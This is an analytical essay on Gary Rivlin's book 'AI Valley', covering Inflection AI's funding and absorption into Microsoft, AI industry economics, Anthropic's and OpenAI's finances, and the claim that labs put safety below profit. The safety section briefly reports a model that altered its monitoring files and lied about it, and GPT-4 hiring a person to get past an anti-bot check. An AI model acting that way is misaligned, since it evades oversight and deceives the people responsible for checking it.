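# Gary Rivlin's "AI Valley": Inflection AI, the generative-AI boom and the labs founded for safety

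## The book, its author and how it was reported

*AI Valley* (2025) is the American journalist Gary Rivlin's account of Silicon Valley's rush to make money from generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. Its subtitle is *Microsoft, Google, and the Trillion-Dollar Race to Cash In on Artificial Intelligence*. The book mainly follows the investor Reid Hoffman and the rise and fall of Inflection AI, a chatbot company he co-founded in 2022. Most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft in 2024.

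Harper Business, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the book on 25 March 2025. The first edition has 292 numbered pages, plus 23 of front matter. It contains an introduction, nineteen chapters, an epilogue and notes on Rivlin's sourcing. The first chapter, "The Creators", covers the early history of AI, and the second, "Lonely Boy", introduces Hoffman. Chapter 4 is named after DeepMind, a London AI lab. The main story starts with OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Later chapters include "The Shiny New Thing", "Cerebral Valley", "Pi" (the name of Inflection's chatbot), "All Gas, No Brakes" and the last, "The Land of the Giants".

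Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, joined the investment firm Greylock in 2009 and has sat on Microsoft's board for about a decade, as Lichtenberg noted in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who started Inflection with him, had co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google for $650 million in 2014. Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches new companies, before he became chief executive of OpenAI. Satya Nadella has been chief executive of Microsoft since 2014 and made the company OpenAI's largest backer.

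### Rivlin and the idea for the book

Rivlin had already covered one technology boom. He studied engineering, learned to program in Fortran and reported on Chicago politics before moving to technology in the mid-1990s, as the internet was taking off. In 1999 he published *The Plot to Get Bill Gates*, when Microsoft was the company the rest of the industry feared. He later worked for the *New York Times*, and by the mid-2000s he had left the Silicon Valley beat. His subjects since then have included New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and small businesses during the pandemic. By his own count, he has written eleven books and won a Pulitzer Prize and two Gerald Loeb Awards, which honour business journalism.

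Rivlin gave the fullest account of how *AI Valley* began in an interview with Glasp, a San Francisco start-up for sharing what people read. In 2022 he was planning a biography of a controversial figure in technology, and he expected that person to make every interview difficult. Then Hoffman sent one of his two or three mass emails a year, which went to more than 2,000 people, announcing that he was co-founding his first company since LinkedIn and that it would work on AI. Rivlin was struck by a line saying that people would no longer have to learn the machine's language, because the machine would learn theirs. He had not thought about artificial intelligence since college. Within days of ChatGPT's release he called a venture capitalist he knew, who told him the moment was perfect, and he began writing a book proposal.

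Rivlin planned to follow three start-ups. Inflection had famous founders and plenty of money but few products. Runway, a New York company that three artists founded in 2018, made software that turns written descriptions into video. Andi, the underdog, was a search company that had raised only a few million dollars and meant to compete with Google. One of its two founders had dropped out of community college, and the other had been working on AI search since 2018.

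Rivlin changed his plan during the reporting. He told Glasp that it took him about six months to see how much of the story belonged to Google, Microsoft and Meta. He had written several chapters about Andi but published only a few paragraphs. Runway got a couple of lines, and he turned the rest of that material into an article for *The Information*, a technology news site. In *Episode 533* of the unSILOed Podcast, Rivlin attributed the change to cost, saying he had gone looking for the next Google and come to think that it was probably Google. The cuts affect how well the book can support its argument, because they left it with a detailed account of only one start-up, which was unusually rich and well connected.

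Rivlin interviewed 150 people. He spent more than a year on research, about six months on writing and another couple of months on rewriting. He planned the first half of the book in advance, on index cards pinned to his wall, and based the second half on events as they happened. His editor pressed him to write about his own decades on the beat, and the book contains first-person comparisons with the 1990s. Other writers were working on the same boom, and he wanted to get the book out quickly. His reporting stops around the end of 2024.

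Rivlin used AI tools throughout his work on the book, sometimes twenty times a day, to transcribe interviews, prepare for meetings and suggest ways to fix a paragraph that wasn't working. He says he never pasted the output directly into the text. He had learned early that chatbots invent things, such as an Emmy win for him, so for research he preferred Perplexity, an AI search service that footnotes its answers.

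The experience made him warmer towards the technology than he had been in the dot-com years. In an interview for Digital Disruption's *Pulitzer-Winning Journalist*, he recalled trying ChatGPT, expecting to be unimpressed, and finding it "magical".

### Hoffman as guide

Rivlin tells stories through people, and Hoffman was involved in most of this one. *AI Valley: The Race for Dominance and the Dialogue We Need to Have*, an attendee's write-up of an April 2025 event in San Francisco, reports Rivlin saying that Hoffman backed OpenAI at its founding in 2015, sat on Microsoft's board and co-founded Inflection. A writer could therefore cover all three companies by following him. HarperCollins's promotional description, which accompanies New Books Network's *Gary Rivlin, "AI Valley"*, credits Hoffman for Rivlin's access to Inflection and OpenAI.

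A published excerpt shows what that access produced. *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"* (Rivlin, 2025) describes how Altman called Hoffman for advice in 2018, after Elon Musk, OpenAI's main funder, walked away. OpenAI's staff were floundering, by Altman's own admission, and Musk was unhappy that Google remained ahead. Musk had proposed to take a majority stake and run OpenAI himself, or to fold it into Tesla, and Altman had refused. Hoffman promised another $10 million and joined the board.

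Few reporters get to reconstruct conversations like these, which show how close OpenAI came to running out of money. But the two people in the scene are allies, and Hoffman is the rescuer. Musk appears only as they saw him. Rivlin reports Musk's private opinion that the company had no chance of success, but doesn't name in the passage who passed it on.

Hoffman also had a financial stake or a position in nearly every company in the story. He was a co-founder of Inflection and a director of Microsoft when Inflection's staff left for Microsoft. In 2026, the interviewer in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match* described him as an investor in both OpenAI and its chief rival, Anthropic. These ties gave him reasons to remember some things more kindly than others, though they don't make his recollections false. Rivlin, who needed him throughout the project, also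 had reasons to stay on good terms with him.

A subtler risk is that the book reflects an investor's point of view. Someone who reports from beside an investor will hear a lot about fundraising, hiring and rivalry, and less from the people who label the data, run the safety tests or use the product. Rivlin even uses Hoffman's word for his own position, telling Digital Disruption that he is a "bloomer", an optimist about AI who still wants safeguards. But his 150 interviews took him well beyond Hoffman's circle of friends, and he saw the company he followed most closely fail. The biography he gave up would have had the opposite problem, since its subject was hostile and he would have had no access.

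### Rosenblatt, Minsky and the lost half-century

Rivlin tells the early history of AI mainly through two men, according to *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, his own summary of the book. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, pioneered neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a list of instructions. His machine took in cards marked with a small square on the left or the right, and it began to tell them apart after about fifty cards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn*. Marvin Minsky of MIT favoured having programmers write out the rules by hand. In Rivlin's telling, Minsky discredited Rosenblatt's ideas and led the field down a dead end that cost it "about half a century". Early researchers were confident of fast progress. Those at a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College expected a machine to beat the best chess players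 within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Minsky declared that most of the problem of AI would be solved within a generation.

Historians would accept the rivalry but question the figure of fifty years. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their critique of Rosenblatt's approach, in 1969. Neural networks came back in the 1980s under the name "connectionism", a revival that Dartmouth Libraries' *Writing Frank Rosenblatt Back Into AI History* mentions. By 1991 a neural network could steer a Chevrolet from Pittsburgh to Erie, Pennsylvania. The gap between the critique and the revival was therefore closer to fifteen years than fifty. Half a century is roughly right only for the time neural networks took to win over the whole field, which Rivlin dates to the mid-2010s.

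Minsky is also an odd choice for the lifelong enemy of neural networks. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) recounts that he built one himself in 1951, a maze-learning machine with forty artificial neurons made from vacuum tubes. He didn't control the funding, either. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* points to a 1996 study by the historian Mikel Olazaran, who quotes a navy research director on how much more money the Pentagon's research agency gave to rule-based AI than the navy gave to Rosenblatt. Hand-written rules also had successes. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used brute-force search and rules written by its programmers, with no neural network.

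Rivlin himself made the most serious qualification. According to the write-up of the San Francisco event, he doubted that embracing machine learning earlier would have made much difference, because it needs a lot of computing power and digital data, and there was too little data to learn from in those decades. If he is right, Minsky delayed the field much less than the summary suggests.

### The technology and the money behind it

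Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Pi run on large language models. These are very big neural networks, which are collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. To train one, engineers feed it text, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the real continuation and adjust the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. They repeat this over a large part of the written internet, then adjust the model further using people's ratings of its answers. Nobody writes down rules of grammar or a list of facts, so, as Rivlin put it in the radio interview behind Michigan Public's *'AI Valley' author worries there's 'so much power'* (2025), even the builders do not fully understand why a model answers as it does.

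In the same interview Rivlin compared chatbots to parrots that repeat words "randomly". This is too simple, because although chance plays some part in the choice of each word, the model weights the options using the preceding text and what it learned in training. Rivlin explains this better in the book. In the excerpt he credits the leap in quality to the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a model weigh the words in a passage by their importance and use the context to predict the next one. An OpenAI scientist said that the Transformer brought more progress in two weeks than the previous two years had.

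It also brought much larger bills. "Compute" is the industry's word for the computing power needed to train and run models. Training a large network can occupy banks of specialised chips for weeks or months. After that, each question from a user adds a small cost, so a popular free chatbot can lose money faster than an unpopular one.

Most start-ups get their money from venture capital. Investors pool their money in a fund, and the fund's managers buy shares in young companies, expecting many to fail and the gains from a few to cover the losses. Those gains can be very large. Hoffman put $37,500 into Facebook early on, and Rivlin told Glasp that the stake was worth $400 million when the company went public, more than ten thousand times the original investment. A start-up raises money in rounds, selling shares in each. Founders who sell a fifth of the company in each of four rounds keep about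 41 per cent, and a company that keeps needing larger sums eventually has little left to sell.

Over Rivlin's career, venture capital has grown from under $10 billion a year in 1995 to more than $300 billion in 2021, according to figures he gave Digital Disruption. Yet even a large Silicon Valley firm, he said, might have about $1 billion in a fund, and by the time he finished his reporting, a single leading model could cost that much to build and run.

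## Inflection AI and the claim that AI favours the largest companies

Hoffman, Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in early 2022 to build a leading model of their own with investors' money. Simonyan had been a principal scientist at DeepMind. Lessonist's *AI Valley by Gary Rivlin* (2025), a blogger's summary of the book, traces the company to a memo in which Suleyman proposed an assistant that would remember earlier conversations, book restaurants and buy presents. Hoffman agreed to co-found the company and give it one day a week.

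The product Inflection released in May 2023 did much less. Pi, short for "personal intelligence", was a chatbot for conversation. Konrad, in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, described Suleyman telling Pi that he had hurt himself at the gym and was worried about a presentation. Pi replied with some sympathy and a question about the presentation. Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that Pi would not write code, school essays or a marketing strategy, and that these limits might make it a little safer.

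Rivlin tried Pi when his son needed brain surgery. He told the radio programme *Fresh Air* (2025) that it struck the right tone and asked how his son was taking the news and how Rivlin was looking after himself. He was impressed, although he thought it asked too many questions and its sympathy meant nothing to him because it came from software.

### How Inflection trained Pi

A chatbot gets much of its manner from the last stage of training. In *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot*, an excerpt from the book, Rivlin (2025) follows the "personality team" that did this work at Inflection. The team included several engineers, two linguists and Rachel Taylor, a former creative director at a London advertising agency. They began by listing traits. Pi should be kind and supportive, not irritable, arrogant or combative.

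The team then had to turn the list into changes in the model. People read Pi's answers and gave each one a numerical score. An algorithm used the scores to adjust the numbers inside the network, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The team repeated the process with the adjusted model. Some labs used people only to mark what a model must avoid, such as violent or homophobic text. Scores also show how good an acceptable answer is, which matters when the aim is warmth.

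Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. People cannot score the millions of answers that training needs, so engineers usually train a second model to predict the score a person would give. The algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to raise the predicted score. Engineers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the chatbot can learn odd phrasing that gets high predicted scores but that people dislike.

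Inflection hired about 600 part-time "teachers", including therapists, to do the scoring, according to the NZ Herald. But the scores could only improve what Pi said within a conversation. According to Lessonist, Pi kept no memory between sessions, so it greeted returning users as new users. This was a serious gap in a product that Suleyman hoped people would keep for years.

### The money, and the Microsoft deal

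Inflection raised $225 million before it had a product. Lessonist reports that $100 million came from Greylock, the largest cheque in the firm's history, and $40 million from Hoffman himself. In June 2023 the company raised another $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Shin and Kahn, 2023, *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I*). That round valued Inflection at $4 billion and brought its total funding to $1.525 billion.

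Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025), another excerpt from the book, opens a few months later, in the autumn of 2023, with co-founders Hoffman and Suleyman discussing their worries about the company's future. Rivlin writes in his own summary that by early 2024 they had concluded they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months, and might need $4 billion or $6 billion more after that.

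So a single year would cost more than Inflection had raised in total. At the June 2023 share price, investors would have received a third of the company for $2 billion. Another $6 billion a year later, at the same share price, would have bought half, leaving the original shareholders with a third. Investors would have needed evidence that Pi was winning before they paid a higher price. Microsoft, Google and Meta each had tens of billions of dollars in cash and did not need to persuade outside investors.

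Nadella had his own reasons to talk. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and told Microsoft only minutes before announcing it. Altman was back within five days, but the episode left Nadella wanting a second source of AI, according to Kahn's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026). On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. The industry calls this a reverse acqui-hire, meaning that a large company hires a start-up's people and licenses its technology without buying the company.

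Microsoft paid about $650 million. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, breaks this down as $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and roughly $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Investors were to receive $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested and keep their shares.

Even at the lower rate, repaying $1.525 billion takes about $1.68 billion. If Inflection owed every investor cash on those terms, more than $1 billion of that had to come from money it had not yet spent. The founders seem to have given up because of the costs they expected, while the company could still pay its current bills.

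### The regulators and what was left of Inflection

Because Microsoft bought no assets in the deal, American law did not automatically require a review. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, thought regulators would certainly have challenged an outright purchase, and pointed out that Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Hoffman posted that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome".

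In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a merger, but cleared this deal. It found that Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use and had not managed to build up its audience. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the matter the same month, after the EU's top court limited the Commission's power to take cases that member states could not review themselves. Press reports in June 2024 said that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating too.

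Inflection survived as a different company. Its new chief executive, Sean White, announced that it would turn to business customers, who could give the technology a personality to match their brand. In *Redefining the Future of AI* (2024), White said that more than a million people used Pi each day. Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors*, called the remaining company "a shell of its former self".

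### The argument from cost

Rivlin treats Inflection's end as an example of something general. His argument has four steps:

- Building and running a leading model costs billions of dollars, and the cost keeps rising.
- Consumer chatbots will not earn that much for years, since most people use them free.
- Only companies with large profits from other businesses can carry the losses until then.
- Start-ups therefore end up inside those companies or fall behind them.

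In *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups*, an adapted excerpt, Rivlin (2026) also describes data and salaries as obstacles for start-ups. Google and Facebook had stores of data that a start-up could not match. Experienced engineers wanted shares, as in earlier booms, but now they also wanted signing bonuses and pay that could exceed $1 million a year. In interviews, Rivlin said that the next Google was probably Google, and he told *Fresh Air* that the contest was almost "a race of attrition", in which Google could lose money for five years or more.

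The most sweeping version of the claim comes from an unnamed founder quoted in Rivlin's summary, who had given up on his start-up and expected no consumer AI start-up to survive the next five to ten years. Lessonist identifies him as Suleyman, speaking to Inflection's staff in March 2024 as he told them he was leaving for Microsoft. A blog summary is weak evidence, but the description fits him. By that account, he was also justifying his departure to shocked employees, which gave him a reason to make start-ups' prospects sound hopeless. The period he named runs to at least 2029, so the forecast is still open.

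### Was money what Inflection lacked?

Pi may simply have lost to ChatGPT. Lessonist gives survey figures from autumn 2023 that put Pi's market share at 2 per cent and ChatGPT's at 52 per cent. Pi was pleasant but had little practical use, while ChatGPT was free and could also write an essay or fix a program. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* pointed to the company's 22,000 top-end Nvidia chips, which had not been enough to save it. Few start-ups had more computing power.

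Inflection also built its own model, which was the expensive way to make a chatbot. Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) recorded Suleyman insisting at a conference in November 2023 that a first-rate product required control of the underlying model. Four months later, newly hired by Microsoft, he told Fortune (2024) that the world already had several cutting-edge models and that the "real challenge" was turning them into products. If his later view was right, Inflection could have rented a model and spent far less.

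Suleyman's years at Microsoft are the closest thing to a test of this claim. He ran its consumer chatbot, Copilot, with the backing of one of the richest companies in the world. A year later, Kahn reports, Copilot was stuck at about 20 million weekly users, while ChatGPT was on its way to 900 million. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Suleyman's division from training large models, which helps explain why the first general-purpose model it tested in public, in August 2025, ranked well down the leaderboards. But the restriction doesn't explain why Copilot had so few users, because Copilot ran on OpenAI's best models.

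Microsoft and OpenAI later renegotiated the contract, and in November 2025 Suleyman set up a "Humanist Superintelligence" team with Simonyan as chief scientist, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 Nadella merged the Copilot teams under other executives and left Suleyman to concentrate on models. Microsoft disputes that it took anything away from him. Suleyman expects it to take two or three years to catch up with the leading labs.

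Money and popularity are hard to separate, though. Inflection might have given Pi a memory and a wider range of uses if it had had more money, and it could have raised that money, as OpenAI did, if Pi had been more popular. High costs explain why Inflection failed less than a year after a weak start, but not why so few people preferred Pi.

### DeepSeek and the price of keeping up

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, appeared to refute the argument in January 2025, just before the book came out. It had built a model close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and technology shares fell sharply. DeepSeek's engineers put the cost of the final training run for their V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

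Rivlin answered that DeepSeek was well funded and had most likely built on American breakthroughs. He told *Fresh Air* that American companies would use the same savings to build models ten times as powerful. He also wrongly called DeepSeek venture-funded. Its money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder. This correction helps his case a little, since it makes DeepSeek another AI lab funded by the profits of a different business.

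His prediction about spending was right. Microsoft's capital spending was $88.2 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Kahn reports a forecast of about $190 billion for 2026. But DeepSeek showed that matching a level of performance costs much less than reaching it first. That helps start-ups that are content to follow. It also makes leading less profitable, because customers can soon get something similar for less, which is a problem for the giants as well as for Inflection.

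### The two exceptions

Rivlin saw that OpenAI and Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and makes the Claude models, did not fit the claim that AI favours the largest companies. On the unSILOed Podcast, he said that OpenAI had just raised another $40 billion and Anthropic had raised about $20 billion in all, but that both still needed more money and faced several years without profit. He worried that such start-ups would survive only if bigger companies absorbed them.

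That view was too gloomy about Anthropic. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Rivlin was right about the high costs: compute and infrastructure alone cost $7.33 billion, three times as much as the year before. In the first half of 2026, however, Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion and its operating loss shrank to $693 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Day-to-day operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

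Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting loss that involved no cash leaving the company, so the total doesn't prove Rivlin's argument. Anthropic had borrowed money on notes that lenders could turn into shares. As the company's estimated value rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss.

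Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it was probably picking up in the fourth. The company went public on 19 November at $83 a share. At that price, Amazon and Google's stakes were worth over $300 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

Anthropic succeeded mainly by selling to businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead largely to an early focus on them. Its success therefore contradicts the broader claim that start-ups cannot pay for leading models, but not the forecast about consumer start-ups. OpenAI is the better test of that forecast because ChatGPT is the most successful consumer product in the field, and Kahn still described the company as loss-making in May 2026.

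The claim that only companies with other profits can bear the losses has proved the least accurate. Outside investors covered the losses of these two companies. Mowshowitz counted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, more than ninety times Inflection's total, and still had $131 billion of it. Even Google's reserves have limits. Axios noted that it planned to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme.

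### How independent are they?

Much of the outside money came from the companies Rivlin had in mind. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports, from papers filed with the offering, that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI over several years and, in late 2025, up to $5 billion to Anthropic.

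OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft. It can now buy computing from Microsoft's competitors, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank led the $40 billion round that Rivlin mentioned. But Microsoft owns 27 per cent of the company, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Hoffman, who has invested in both labs and, like Microsoft, has little need to care which one wins, told an interviewer in 2026 that there was room for both to win, Lichtenberg reported.

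Anthropic also relies on the giants to reach its customers, and this dependence has grown along with its sales. Cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models alongside competing ones, brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic without absorbing it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon was to own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.7 per cent, but their shares generally carry no votes, and a company belonging to the founders was to hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power. Anthropic's founders also kept their team, whereas Inflection's handed theirs to Microsoft. Lichtenberg writes that the giants rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and offer rival AI of their own. They can therefore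 make money from a start-up's success without running it, a possibility that "the next Google is Google" leaves out.

The weak point is the contracts for compute. Anthropic must pay its three largest cloud suppliers over the coming years whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that a fall in demand would put severe pressure on the company's finances. Google could cover a bad year in AI from its advertising profits, but Anthropic would have to find the money somewhere else.

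## The claim that safety came second to money

A lab that owes billions of dollars for computing power has to keep selling. Rivlin's other main claim is that AI labs gave up their founding principles for money. In his own summary of the book, he writes, "Safety takes a distant second to making money." His examples there are DeepMind and OpenAI, whose founders set rules meant to keep decisions from being based only on profit.

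Rivlin's claim depends on whether labs chose money or speed over safety, for example by breaking a promise that blocked a contract or by releasing a model before testing it properly. Decisions in which a lab gave up money or time for safety count against it. Growing rich would not prove the claim, because a careful company can also grow rich. The reasons for a lab's decisions also matter, since its leaders may have needed money for compute, feared losing the race that followed ChatGPT, or simply wanted wealth or control. In his summary, Rivlin gives the race the most weight.

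### What Rivlin means by safety

In his summary, Rivlin names job loss and autonomous weapons as the risks to manage, but he raised others in interviews. He told *Fresh Air* that he worried about AI in war and surveillance, and about scammers who need only seconds of someone's voice to imitate it. On the unSILOed Podcast he added bias, saying it scared him that companies use AI to choose whom to interview and courts use it to decide how long a sentence should be. According to Michigan Public, perhaps his biggest fear is that a few people will hold too much power.

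Rivlin ranks human extinction low among his worries about AI. He told *Fresh Air* that a robot takeover was possible only in the long term, and that he wished people would deal with dangers already in sight. Yet in the same interview he described a model that changed the files used to monitor it and then lied about it. He also mentioned that GPT-4, in a test before its release, had hired a person online to get past a check designed to keep bots out. People who fear losing control of AI worry about this sort of behaviour, so he takes their concern more seriously than his jokes about laser-eyed robots suggest.

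Rivlin's definition of safety affects the verdict on each lab, because a lab could do well by one definition and badly by another. DeepMind's founders asked for limits on weapons and surveillance, which are among Rivlin's own concerns. OpenAI's founders wrote more about losing control of a very powerful AI, or letting one person control it.

### Doomers, bloomers and zoomers

Rivlin borrows his labels from Hoffman. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, Hoffman described doomers as people who fear that AI will destroy humanity or that people will do terrible things with it. He said zoomers think technology is always good and want to accelerate, and bloomers are in between. On the podcast *The Story*, he added "gloomers" and said that doomers do call themselves that.

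In *Superagency* (2025), which Hoffman wrote with Greg Beato, gloomers worry about near-term harms such as bias and lost jobs, and think talk of extinction distracts from them. Rivlin's fears are close to theirs, but he still calls himself a bloomer because he expects AI to do a great deal of good in medicine, science and education. The labels are not neutral, since Hoffman is a bloomer too and gave his own camp the most attractive name and the reasonable middle position.

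Rivlin wants modest regulation. He told Digital Disruption only that there should be "some regulation". In Newt's World's *Episode 835* (2025), he described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as "pretty gentle". He said it required companies building the most advanced models to have outsiders try to break them and to share the results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Rivlin wanted guidelines on surveillance and warfare, but he opposed the six-month pause some people called for in 2023, saying nobody can slow discovery. His case for rules was partly commercial. He expected an AI disaster sooner or later and feared it would turn an already nervous public against a useful technology.

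In his summary, Rivlin writes that the zoomers had clearly won by the start of 2025. His evidence is the AI summit in Paris that February, where the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, dismissed "handwringing about safety" and the United States and Britain refused to sign a non-binding declaration. The summit does show a change of mood among governments. But Britain said it objected partly because the text did not deal properly with national security, which is not a typical zoomer concern. A meeting of governments also cannot establish how carefully the labs were working.

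### What became of DeepMind's conditions

Rivlin's first example begins with DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. According to his summary, the founders insisted that Google never use DeepMind's AI for the military or for state surveillance, and that it set up an independent ethics board. They had turned down more money from Facebook out of concern for safety, because they did not trust its motto, "move fast and break things".

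He writes that Google abandoned both promises at the start of 2025, which is only partly right. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google removed that promise from its published principles on 4 February 2025. But that promise was separate from the terms of the DeepMind sale. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made it publicly in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. The sale terms were already under strain by August 2024, when *Time* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts.

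The ethics board failed much earlier. Google never published a list of its members. Walter Isaacson writes in *Elon Musk* (2023) that it met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and that Hoffman attended. In 2019 Google announced a separate, public council of eight members, who were to meet four times that year. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that Google cancelled the council after little more than a week because of controversy over several members. Both bodies were gone years before ChatGPT was released, so the race that Rivlin blames cannot have ended them.

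Money is not an obvious explanation for the 2025 decision either, because Google's search business made it so rich that it did not need weapons contracts. Demis Hassabis, one of the two executives who announced the new principles, had co-founded DeepMind and sold it on condition that the military would not use its work. He was now helping to drop a similar promise. He and his colleague James Manyika gave competition with other countries as the reason, and wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis may have changed his mind about the world, or he may have been defending his employer's decision.

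### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015 so that investors could not push it to put profit first. In the published excerpt about Musk's departure, Rivlin traces the idea to a quarrel that summer between Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page thought AI would elevate humanity, while Musk thought it was more likely to doom humanity. A few weeks later Musk met Altman and others at a hotel, where they came up with the plan for OpenAI. Rivlin's summary, which divides the industry into zoomers and bloomers, leaves out the fear of catastrophe that helped create OpenAI.

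According to the excerpt, Altman changed OpenAI's structure because it needed more money. After Musk left in 2018, even Hoffman's $10 million was far less than Altman now thought he needed. In 2019 he created a for-profit subsidiary that answered to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI warned investors in every funding agreement that its charter ranked above any duty to make a profit. The first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in, a limit that Rivlin says only a venture capitalist would call a cap. Someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion.

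He has a point, although the cap would have mattered in a very successful company. If Facebook had imposed the same limit, Hoffman's $37,500 would have earned him at most $3.75 million instead of about $400 million.

OpenAI (2024) published internal emails that date the decision earlier. The selection is partisan, because OpenAI made it during a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of betraying its mission, and it wanted to show that he had once favoured a for-profit too. But the messages are detailed. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading scientist, told Musk that OpenAI should expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Sutskever thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Nine days later another co-founder, Greg Brockman, proposed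 that OpenAI become a for-profit company from 2018.

All this happened more than five years before ChatGPT, so the cost of compute explains OpenAI's turn towards investors much better than the race to cash in on chatbots does. But OpenAI was already in a race with Google. Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant at zero unless its resources and performance changed dramatically. These emails support Rivlin's account, in the excerpt, of Musk's low opinion of OpenAI.

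The founders' own ambitions also played a part. Musk sought a majority stake and had a public benefit corporation registered in September 2017. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that month that the deal could give him absolute control of AGI. They also admitted that they had not challenged him sooner because they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Their message is among the most direct evidence for Rivlin's claim in this story, because two founders of a nonprofit said that the hope of money had made them careless about who would control a technology they thought could end in dictatorship. But they said so in order to stop the deal, and they succeeded.

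OpenAI's safeguards proved weak. In November 2015 Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. Seven years later, according to former director Helen Toner, the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT (Lazzaro, 2024). Toner also said that Altman gave the board misleading information about the company's safety measures. ChatGPT was probably not the kind of technology Altman had in mind in 2015, but a board cannot judge the danger of a release it doesn't know about.

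The capped-profit structure let the board cancel all the investors' equity if safety required it, according to a draft reply to Musk from October 2022 that is among the published messages. The directors took the milder step of firing Altman in November 2023. They could not make even that dismissal last, so they were unlikely to wipe out billions of dollars of investors' money.

### The race, and the case for releasing early

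Google's behaviour is better evidence for the effect of ChatGPT. Rivlin told *Fresh Air* that Google had a similar chatbot by about 2020 but was afraid to release it. Large companies remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was denying the Holocaust within a day of its release in 2016. Google also had a profitable business to protect, which gave it a financial reason to wait as well. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google risked losing its position if it waited, so it hurried out products of its own. Rivlin told Digital Disruption that in 2023 and 2024 Google fell "flat on their face" every time it stepped on stage.

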